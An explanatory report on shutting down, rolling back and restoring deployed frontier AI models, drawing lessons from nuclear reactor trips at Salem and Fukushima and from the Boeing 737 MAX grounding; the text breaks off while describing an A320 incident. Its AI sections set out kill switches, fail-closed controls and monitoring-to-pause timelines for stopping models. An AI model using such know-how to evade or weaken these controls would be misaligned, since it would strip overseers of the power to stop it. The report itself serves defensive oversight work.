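# Shutting down, rolling back and restoring deployed frontier AI systems

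## What do shutdown, rollback and recovery mean for an AI model in service?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and run them around the clock for users over the internet. The most capable are called frontier models. When one proves faulty or dangerous, its developer can limit what it does or who may use it (restriction), switch it off (shutdown), or return to an earlier version (rollback). Restoring acceptable service afterwards is called recovery. Nuclear operators, airlines and stock exchanges face the same tasks with their own systems and have decades more experience.

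A model in the narrow sense is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The developer can keep copies of the weights in ordinary files and run any copy without retraining. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Weights can't respond to users on their own, so the developer builds a serving system around them: servers, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), safety filters, routing, and connections to outside tools. The distinction matters in an emergency because engineers can often change a serving system within minutes, while new weights take far longer to make.

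### The path of one request

Suppose an accountant asks a bookkeeping application to find last March's unpaid invoices. The firm behind the application has no model of its own, so its software sends the question to an AI developer's interface, which checks the firm's account and usage limits. Routing software picks a group of servers. A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that blocks or reroutes risky requests and outputs, screens the text. The servers then run the model's weights and produce a reply piece by piece. In this example, the model first replies with a request to search the firm's invoice database. The application runs the search and returns the results, and the model produces the final answer, which a classifier may also screen before the accountant sees it. Details vary by company. The accountant and the bookkeeping firm are both downstream users, meaning people,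 companies or programs that depend on a model someone else runs.

Someone could stop the traffic at almost any point on this path. The developer could cancel the firm's account, set the router to send nothing to a given model, tighten the classifier, cut the database connection or remove the weights from the servers.

A fault can also sit at any of these points, and from outside it may be hard to tell which. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault that looked to users like a worse model. On 5 August 2025 the company's routing began to send some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread requests across servers then raised the share, to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up questions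 tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

### One set of weights, many places

The same weights usually run in several places at once, and an order to stop a model has to reach all of them. Anthropic offered Claude through its own platform and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It ran on three families of chips, with each running copy spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic began releasing its fix for the routing error on 4 September, and the release was complete on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September.

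A shutdown also has to reach the copies that developers use internally to write code, run experiments and train further models. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to see which could safely resume. OpenAI uses different systems to stop research jobs and public services. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that the company describes its public serving as more centralised and already equipped with ways to take a model down, whereas its research code is scattered and changes often. Switching off the public product may therefore leave the same weights running internally.

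A partner company may also hold a copy of the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for handling such emergencies, advises developers to keep a record of who has the weights and where they run. Its proposals only work while the developer controls access, because the developer can shut down very little once anyone can download the weights.

### Restriction, shutdown, rollback and recovery

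A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. On Monday, a developer releases a new version of an AI office assistant that can open, move and delete users' files. By Wednesday, customers are complaining that it sometimes deletes documents they need when they ask it to tidy a folder.

A restriction cuts off some users, functions or uses while the model keeps running. Restrictions range from blocking a single account to banning whole fields of use. For this fault, a narrow restriction that removes only the delete function might well be enough.

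A shutdown stops all inference by the model, or all access to it. These differ because a developer can close every customer's access while its own staff keep using the model. The developer may also have a kill switch, which is a control prepared in advance that stops a system quickly and without the system's cooperation. One example is a command that makes the servers refuse every request. A message asking the assistant to stop deleting things is not a kill switch, because it works only if the assistant complies.

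Stopping the assistant may leave tasks half finished and scheduled programs still due to run. If it was halfway through moving ten thousand files, half of them are now in the wrong place, and a clean-up program it scheduled for midnight will still run. Engineers say a stopped system is in a safe state when it does no further harm. Reaching a safe state here means finding and cancelling the scheduled program as well as halting the model.

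Rollback returns either the weights or the serving system to an earlier version, and the right choice depends on what Monday's release changed. If the release included a new system prompt, restoring the old one may fix the problem. If the new weights are the problem, the developer has to load the old ones. Many real rollbacks leave the weights unchanged. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change on 9 July 2025 to machines that managed other machines. It disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function for about 35, and engineers reversed the change. Neither kind of rollback restores documents that the assistant has already deleted.

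Recovery means restoring acceptable service after a shutdown, restriction or rollback. Acceptable service can be well short of what users had before. For the office assistant, recovery could mean retraining it on the cases that went wrong, adding a confirmation step before any deletion, testing both changes, and readmitting a few customers before the rest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model in internal use, repaired the model and its safeguards, tested the result, and then restored limited access.

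In the meantime, a fallback model, which takes over requests when the first model is unavailable, may keep serving customers. Developers can test beforehand whether it works well enough by running a drill, a rehearsal of the emergency procedure on paper, in simulation or on the live system.

A developer may also set a recovery time target, the longest a service may stay down. In finance, this is called the recovery time objective. VITA's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*, a glossary entry from the US state of Virginia's information technology agency, specifies that the service must return to a stated level. Without a stated level, nobody could say whether an assistant that answers questions but cannot open files has recovered. Targets also carry a risk, since a developer that has promised to restore service within four hours has a reason to bring a model back before anyone understands the fault.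 O'Brien and colleagues suggest that service contracts make exceptions for such emergencies.

A fail-closed control stops the system it controls when the control itself breaks down. OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, works this way for research jobs. Raj explains that each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses all inference requests. Failing closed prevents jobs from continuing when nobody can stop them, but it also means that a harmless crash in the control halts work.

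### Where the time goes

How long a dangerous model keeps running depends on three delays:

stopping time = detection time + decision time + execution time

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until a person notices it or a monitoring program flags it. Decision time runs from then until a person orders a stop or an automatic rule triggers one. Execution time runs from then until the stop takes effect. Companies tend to quote execution time, which is often the shortest of the three.

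Suppose the office assistant begins deleting files at 01:00 and an alarm goes off at 01:40. The engineer on duty immediately sees that the problem is serious, but only two executives can order a shutdown, and both are asleep. They approve it at 07:30, and shutting the assistant down takes another ten minutes. The table compares this timeline with what would happen under two possible improvements.

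| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 40 min | 350 min | 10 min | 400 min |
| A switch that works in ten seconds | 40 min | 350 min | 10 sec | about 390 min |
| The engineer on duty may decide, and takes 15 minutes | 40 min | 15 min | 10 min | 65 min |

The much faster switch saves barely ten minutes. Changing who may give the order saves more than five and a half hours.

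O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar night in one of their scenarios. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults a prepared plan and orders the shutdown without them. By then, an automatic rule has cut off most users because more than 3% of responses had drawn complaints. Such rules act quickly, but a badly set one will shut down a model that is working properly.

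OpenAI's published figures for its research systems show similar proportions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the work. Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to carry out a stop, and Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce this to zero. If all three delays reached their limits, that reduction would shorten the total of about an hour by about 1%. The reduction would be a larger share of the total when a monitoring system sends the stop order itself, because the 30 minutes for human judgement would no longer apply.

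Detecting a fault can take much longer than all the other steps in recovery. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and it reversed the change eight days later, on 2 September. The company's routine tests had missed the problem, its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other faults were causing different symptoms at the same time.

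### Why reloading is quick and retraining is slow

To load a model's weights, servers copy them from stored files into the chips' memory. *Breaking the Ice*, a 2026 study of start-up delays, found that loading time is directly proportional to model size. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights in 805 gigabytes of files. Standard software took 45 to 117 seconds to load it onto one four-chip machine. With the researchers' own method, a machine that already held the model could copy it to several others in about a third of a second.

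Any change of weights means reloading the whole model (*InstantInfer*, 2026), so a company going back to old weights has to do this on every machine that runs the model. It will probably also want to test the old version before sending it millions of requests, but the copying itself takes only seconds or minutes.

To find a model's weights during training, computers predict a batch of text, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly and repeat the process a vast number of times. Each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can speed up a step but cannot run all the steps at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027 if that trend continued. It argues that runs longer than that would make little economic sense.

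Developers first build a general base model, which is the part that takes months, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Repairing a fault from the later training may require repeating only that stage, but repairing a fault in the base model could mean starting over.

### No replacement, and people who depend on the model

Quick reloading helps only if the developer has a sound version to load. Earlier versions may share the fault, particularly if several releases were built from one base model. The engineer's blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* quizzes models about dated events and estimates that every Anthropic model from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards came from a single base training run. This is an outsider's inference, and a shared base does not prove a shared fault, but a possible shared base is a reason to test the old version before relying on it. O'Brien and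 colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions along with the current one when nobody knows whether rolling back would help, and they accept that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases.

Stopping a model also does harm, and the harm grows with the number of people who have built something on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been up long enough for much to depend on it. Developers can no longer count on that. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 after a US government order, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Where a model supports an emergency service or a power company, an abrupt stop could lead to deaths. The people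 who must order a shutdown know this, which is one reason they decide slowly.

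## How do nuclear plants shut down, and why does the danger outlast the shutdown?

Nuclear plants avoid much of the delay in ordering a shutdown by letting instruments trigger it. A reactor makes heat by fission, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and each split releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting all of them into the core ends this chain reaction. Engineers call an emergency insertion a reactor trip, or scram. The core keeps producing heat afterwards because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and that heat alone can melt the fuel. A plant is therefore safe only when it has stopped the reaction and can keep the core cool.

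### From sensor to falling rods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, explains how a trip works in one common design, using the pressure of the reactor's cooling water as an example. Four sensors measure this pressure, each in its own channel with separate wiring and power supply. An electronic switch in each channel compares the reading with a limit, here 2,385 pounds per square inch. If the pressure goes over the limit, the switch's output drops to zero, and a relay opens in each of two independent logic circuits.

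The logic circuits act only when at least two channels pass the limit. They then cut the current to the coils that hold two circuit breakers closed. The breakers open, the mechanisms that hold up the control rods lose power, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. The two breakers are in series on the same power line, so opening either one drops every rod. Losing electrical power has the same effect as a trip signal, which makes the system fail-closed. Operators can also trip the reactor with a switch in the control room.

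Technicians test most of this equipment while the reactor runs. They test the logic by sending pulses through it that are too short to trip a breaker. To test a breaker, they first close a bypass breaker beside it, which keeps the rods powered. If someone tries to bypass both breakers at once, an interlock opens both bypass breakers.

### What voting does to missed and false trips

A missed trip can wreck the core, while a false trip loses electricity output and disturbs a plant that was running normally. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System*, a manual for reactors made by Combustion Engineering, explains how a four-channel design limits both risks. With only one channel, a dead sensor could prevent a trip. Adding a second channel, and letting either one trip the reactor, prevents this but lets a single faulty sensor cause a false trip. With three channels and two votes required, one faulty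 channel can neither prevent a trip nor cause one. But during a test, technicians put one of the three into its tripped state, and then either of the other two can trip the reactor alone. With four channels, they can bypass the one being tested and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

Some invented failure rates show the size of the effect. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of staying silent when it should signal, and a 1% chance on any given day of signalling for no reason. Suppose also that the channels fail independently. Under two-out-of-four voting, a missed trip requires at least three silent channels:

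4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

A false trip requires at least two false signals on the same day:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

| Channels needed to trip | Missed trips, per demand | False trips, per day |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two of three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| Two of four | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |

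Two-out-of-four voting trips the reactor when at least two of four channels signal a trip. This makes missed trips about 25 times rarer and false trips about 34 times rarer than letting either of two channels trip the reactor alone. Going from three channels to four doubles the false trips but cuts missed trips by a factor of 75.

All of this holds only if the channels fail independently. If one shared fault disabled all four channels once in every 10,000 demands, it would cause about 25 missed trips for every one caused by separate failures, and a fifth identical sensor would hardly help. Voting among sensors also doesn't protect against failures in later parts of the system, such as the breakers.

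### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up and had reached 20% power when the water level fell too low in a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling water. The protection system sent a valid trip signal, but both breakers failed to open. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again on the same kind of signal, and operators tripped the reactor by hand after 25 seconds.

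The manual switch worked because it had a second way to open the breakers. The automatic signal only cut the current to a coil in each breaker. This should have released a latch, but the latches had jammed. The manual switch also cut that current, but at the same time it sent current to another coil, the shunt trip coil, which could open the breaker separately.

The three-second response on 22 February was partly luck. In *Salem Restart*, a report from the NRC's executive director for operations, Dircks (1983) found that on both days the operators needed 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant and begin a manual trip. On the first day they had started before the automatic signal came, because an electrical fault had already set off many alarms. Someone then accidentally pulled the trip handle off the control board and had to put it back before using it. On the second day the operators did not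 trust their panel. Those whom NRC staff interviewed could not say whether a red light meant that the system had demanded a trip or that a breaker had opened. They did not realise that the automatic system had failed until about half an hour after the event.

Nobody noticed the first failure at the time. A computer had printed the sequence of events, but the company didn't re-examine the printout closely until 26 February, after NRC inspectors asked about it. By then the staff had restarted the reactor with both breakers faulty and needed to trip it by hand again.

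Dircks lists dirt, wear and poor lubrication among the likely causes. The company had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers between installing them and January 1983, when it had them serviced after a similar failure at Salem's other reactor. The work order described that job as unrelated to safety, so the quality department did not review it. Routine testing had not caught the problem either. Staff tested one of the two breakers each month, and both had opened properly in real trips on 20 February, two days before they jammed. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* acknowledges that the agency had sent plants bulletins about closely related breaker faults in 1977 and 1979. The agency fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice*.

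### Restart reviews and the 1984 rule

Before Salem could restart, the NRC required the manufacturer to test each replacement latch assembly 25 times and the plant to test it ten more times after installing it. Operators would also have to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the panel clearly showed a trip demand, without first assessing the rest of the plant. That instruction removes most of the decision time but causes some unnecessary trips.

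In July 1983 the NRC extended several of these lessons to other plants. Its letter *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) asked owners to show that they could fully explain any unplanned shutdown, including how the safety equipment had behaved, before restarting. For Salem, Dircks specified operator interviews, a check of the event records, management authorisation and a later review by safety committees. The July letter also called for the automatic signal to operate the shunt trip coil in plants like Salem. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* confirms that Westinghouse reactors now work this way.

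A federal rule followed in June 1984. It covers anticipated transients without scram, in which a disturbance that a plant should expect during its life is followed by a failed trip. The eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* gives the current text. Plants with pressurised water reactors, the type at Salem, must have extra equipment that starts the flow of emergency water to the steam generators and stops the turbine if a trip fails. This equipment must be independent of the trip system and different in kind, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the rods and a system that injects water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons.

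The rule requires a complete second scram system in reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox, but not in Westinghouse reactors like Salem's. An NRC task force had proposed adding one to Westinghouse reactors too. At a meeting of NRC advisers, one adviser asked how that would fix a failure the task force itself had blamed on poor maintenance and management. The objection is reasonable, since a plant can neglect two systems as easily as one, but systems with different mechanisms are less likely to jam at the same time.

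The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, published in 2003, found no complete failure of a trip system since 1984, though breaker problems still occurred. It estimated the failure rate at probably less than one in 10,000 demands, with wide uncertainty because failures are rare. Plants also reduced automatic trips from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to about one per reactor every two years from 1997. If one trip in 10,000 failed, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one failed trip every 25 years at the old rate and one every 200 years at the new rate.

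### Heat after the trip

Even a perfect trip leaves the radioactive fragments in the fuel. Control rods absorb neutrons, but they cannot slow radioactive decay, and each decay releases a little energy. Engineers call the result decay heat. A common approximation, usually credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, estimates it as a share of the reactor's earlier power:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

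Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term shrinks as the fragments decay. The second corrects for the limited time the reactor had to build up long-lived fragments, so a reactor that ran for a day produces less decay heat than one that ran for a year.

For a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year and shut down an hour ago, t is 3,600 seconds and T is 31,536,000 seconds.

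- 3,600^−0.2 ≈ 0.1944
- 31,539,600^−0.2 ≈ 0.0316
- 0.066 × (0.1944 − 0.0316) ≈ 0.0107

The core is still producing about 1.07% of its former power, or 32 megawatts. That is enough to turn about 14 kilograms of boiling water into steam every second, or some 50 tonnes an hour. The same calculation for other times gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
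| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

Most of the drop in decay heat comes early. Because the exponent is small, the first term of the decay-heat formula halves only when the time since shutdown grows 32-fold. Operators therefore have to keep water moving past the fuel for weeks after shutdown.

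The formula is rough, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that the papers usually cited for it do not seem to contain it. Argonne expects formulas of this type to come within a factor of two of measured heat and to err on the high side, especially after the first few days. Hokkaido University (2025) compared the version with the 0.066 constant against a simulation that tracked 1,300 fission products and found good agreement. Even a twofold error would not change the conclusion, since 16 megawatts would still boil away about 25 tonnes of water an hour.

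### Fukushima: a successful trip and three ruined cores

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, an earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the three reactors then running shut down automatically. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 Accident Timeline* shows that all of Unit 1's control rods were fully inserted by 14:47. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but emergency diesel generators started within about a minute and kept the cooling systems going.

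The first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) by INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety institute. The plant's designers had allowed for a tsunami 5.7 metres high, but this one reached 14 to 15 metres. By 15:41 Units 1 to 4 had lost all alternating current, which runs the large pumps, and Units 1 and 2 had also lost their batteries. The reactors had been off for 55 minutes by then. Since they had been running for months, the approximation gives a decay heat of about 1% of full power.

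Unit 1 at Fukushima had a backup cooler, called an isolation condenser, that turned steam from the reactor back into water. The loss of power shut it down. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) traces this to fail-safe control logic. Losing power makes the trip system drop the rods and stop the chain reaction, but the cooler's fail-safe response removed cooling that the core still needed. Designers have to choose the safe response to losing power separately for each part, and their choice for the cooler was wrong for a total loss of power.

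The cooler had stopped, but the operators at first assumed it was working. Their indicators were dead, and radiation and blocked access kept them from checking the valves. INPO judged that damage to the core may have begun that same day. Steam-driven pumps kept Units 2 and 3 cool for longer, but the pumps eventually stopped too, and the fuel overheated. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

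One generator at Unit 6 kept running because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood. Workers connected it to Unit 5 as well, so both reactors stayed cool. They had also been shut down for months before the earthquake and were producing far less heat. According to a summary of findings from the IAEA (2016), the United Nations' nuclear agency, control of the chain reaction succeeded in all six units, but heat removal failed.

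### Deadlines and exercises

US plants also work to deadlines when the reactor is running normally but some of its safety equipment has failed. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment it needs and how long it may run without each item. If one of two emergency cooling systems is out of order, operators usually have 72 hours to repair it. If both are out, the NRC's standard specifications allow one hour to prepare, seven hours in total to shut the reactor down and 37 hours in total to reach cold shutdown, with the water below its normal boiling point. These limits let staff shut down in a controlled way while most of the plant still works.

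Deadlines are much shorter in an emergency. Appendix E of the NRC's licensing regulations requires operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of instruments showing that the plant has crossed a set threshold. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities, and a companion rule gives them at most an hour to tell the NRC. Salem shows why regulators write such limits down. Dircks found that the company had reported significant events about 30 minutes late three times in under a month, including both failed trips.

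Appendix E, as quoted in the Federal Register (2005), also requires each site to exercise its emergency plan every two years. The exercise must test the procedures and their timing, the emergency equipment, the communications and the system for warning the public. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) requires nearby state and local governments to participate fully. The NRC grades the plant owner's performance, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency grades the state and local responders, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power and Emergency Preparedness*.

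Most of the evidence on how well the full plans would work comes from these exercises. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the industry's trade body, NEI, reports that there has been no general emergency, the most serious class, since regulators set the criteria after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC fixes the date of each exercise more than a year ahead because so many organisations take part, so an exercise reveals little about how people would respond to an unexpected emergency at night.

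The larger gap is in which accidents planners think to rehearse. In 1990 Japan's regulators explicitly said there was no need to consider a long loss of alternating-current power, according to the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a civilian inquiry. Fukushima's emergency procedures therefore did not cover losing all power, instruments and controls at once, and its operators had never trained for it. The shift team read the manuals by flashlight and found that the instructions assumed a working control panel, according to the National Research Council. Staff used batteries from vehicles to restore some instruments and pumped water into the reactors with fire engines, a method the accident procedures had not mentioned.

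## How does aviation take a faulty system out of use and bring it back?

Pilots cannot shut down a whole airliner in flight, so they switch off the faulty part and fly with what remains until they can land. On the ground, an airline can hold back one aircraft, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of a type.

### Leaving with something broken

Airliners often take off with something out of order. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of service at departure and sets a time limit and conditions for each. It serves much the same purpose as a nuclear plant's technical specifications. The manufacturer and the regulator first agree on a master list for the aircraft type. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master but not looser.

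Most items fall into standard classes that allow three, ten or 120 days for repair, not counting the day someone found the fault. A failed air-conditioning unit, for instance, may be acceptable for ten days if the crew fly lower than usual. Mechanics label the broken item so the next crew know about it. Anything that affects safe flight and is not on the list must work, and airlines cannot use the list to fly with broken equipment that a regulator has specifically ordered them to keep working.

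Engineers write these lists in advance so that a captain with a full cabin and a late departure doesn't have to judge each fault on the spot. The time limits also keep a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent.

### The last moment to abandon a take-off

Once the aircraft is rolling, the crew can still abandon the takeoff and stop on the runway, but only up to a speed called V1. They calculate V1 before each departure from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Above V1 the aircraft may run off the end if they brake, so they take off even if an engine has failed. The aircraft can climb without that engine and return to land.

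A simplified calculation shows how sharp the limit is. Suppose an aircraft gains 2 metres per second of speed every second. When the crew decide to stop, two seconds pass before the brakes take hold, and the brakes then remove 3 metres per second every second. If the crew decide at speed v, the runway they need, in metres, is

v²/4 + 2v + v²/6

The terms are the distances covered while speeding up, reacting and braking. On a 2,500-metre runway, the crew can decide to stop at up to about 75 metres per second, or 146 knots. If they decide at a speed ten knots higher, they need about 2,840 metres and run off the end at speed.

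Crews have only seconds to decide whether to abandon a takeoff, so airlines make most of the decision for them in advance. At low speed, up to about 80 or 100 knots depending on the airline, crews stop for almost any warning. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for a few serious faults, such as a fire or a failed engine. After V1, they continue the takeoff unless the aircraft clearly cannot fly.

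### Switching off a system in flight

In flight, pilots can disconnect the autopilot with a thumb button. Some automatic systems keep working after that, and the cockpit may have separate cutout switches for them, which remove power from the motor that the system controls. A cutout is a kill switch because it works whatever the computer is commanding. The Boeing 737 has two for the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabiliser, which pilots call trimming, raises or lowers the nose.

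Some emergencies leave no time to look anything up, so pilots learn the first actions by heart. If a 737's stabiliser starts moving on its own, they hold the control column firmly and disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle. If the movement continues, they set both cutout switches. They then open the handbook for the remaining steps.

Airlines send pilots back to a simulator, typically every six to twelve months, where an examiner watches them deal with engine failures and other faults. Pilots who fail have to retrain and pass before they carry passengers again. Simulator practice is only useful for faults that the simulator reproduces correctly. A 737 MAX crew died after failing to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser in flight. Boeing later said, in May 2019, that it had corrected the software of its 737 MAX simulators, including the force needed to turn that wheel.

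### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The pilots did not understand what was happening, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

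On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after it left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. This crew knew about the cutout switches and used them. The flight recorders recorded the sequence of events. Stabiliser positions run from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, and the crew had set 5.6 for take-off.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:32 | Automatic voice calls V1 | 5.6 |
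| 05:38:44 | Left sensor fails and sets off a false stall warning | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain trims back up | 2.3 afterwards |
| 05:40:38 | Crew set the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third push, and nothing moves | 2.3 |
| 05:41:54 | First officer reports that the hand wheel is not working | 2.3 |
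| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts again, with the motor back on | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recorders stop | |

The sensor failed 12 seconds after V1, too late to abandon the takeoff. The crew set the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, which stopped its third push from having any effect. But the switches also cut off the pilots' own electric trim, because it used the same motor. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel beside their knees, linked to the tail by cables. The stabiliser was still tilted far nose-down, so they had to pull on their control columns with 80 to 110 pounds of force to hold the nose up.

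They could not turn the wheel. Air pressing on the tail loads the mechanism, and the load grows roughly with the square of the speed. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was passing 340 knots, its maximum permitted speed. A pilots' forum post, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, reproduces investigators' later finding from a test rig that the wheel barely moved at 220 knots with the stabiliser at about this setting. At 340 knots the load would be about 2.4 times as great.

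Cutting off the motor had stopped the faulty system but had not put the aircraft in a safe state. About two and a half minutes later, the crew most likely switched the motor back on, since the recorder shows electric trim working again. They used the trim only briefly before MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board.

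Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. France's accident investigation agency, BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially between the sensor failure and the first push. The criticism has some force, because reducing power would have made the wheel easier to turn, and Boeing had noted in its instructions after the Lion Air crash that pilots could relieve the load with electric trim before using the switches.

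The procedure therefore worked best if the crew followed its steps in the right order, and they had to do this while a false stall warning shook the captain's control column and the captain's display showed wrong speeds. They had little preparation. Aviation Week reports that after the Lion Air crash, regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's written instructions but had not required formal training.

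### Grounding the 737 MAX

The MAX fleet kept flying for the 132 days between the two crashes. Regulators had chosen to rely on pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor, and the second crash, of flight 302, showed that this was not enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited MAX flights three days later, on 13 March 2019, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). Many other countries had already done so.

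Regulators usually deal with a dangerous fault through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or replace something by a deadline. Airlines can often keep flying the aircraft until then. In March 2019 the FAA had no repair to order for the Boeing 737 MAX, so it banned the aircraft from flying.

Boeing had no earlier version of the MAX to return to. It had added MCAS to meet certification requirements, and every MAX in service had it. The company had to write new software and convince regulators that it was safe. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

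The FAA lifted the ban on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. On the same day, the agency issued a directive that replaced the ban for existing US aircraft. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that each of these aircraft needed the corrective work before it could fly again.

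Before returning the aircraft to service, airlines had to install the new software, separate some of the wiring, train their pilots and prepare the aircraft after their long storage (Boeing, 2020). The shutdown itself made this last step necessary, since aircraft that have stood for over a year need a thorough check even if nothing was wrong with them. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme (AIN, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020). It kept the power to certify newly built aircraft, a task it had previously partly delegated to Boeing (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

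American Airlines began flying the MAX between New York and Miami on 29 December 2020, 41 days after the ban ended. According to Law360's *The 737 Max Returns To Flight*, United planned to follow in February and Southwest in March. Regulators in other countries decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly again.

### The A320 software rollback of November 2025

Airbus, unlike Boeing, could return to earlier software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped for four to five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings that the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and that 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and levelled the aircraft, and the pilots diverted to Tampa.

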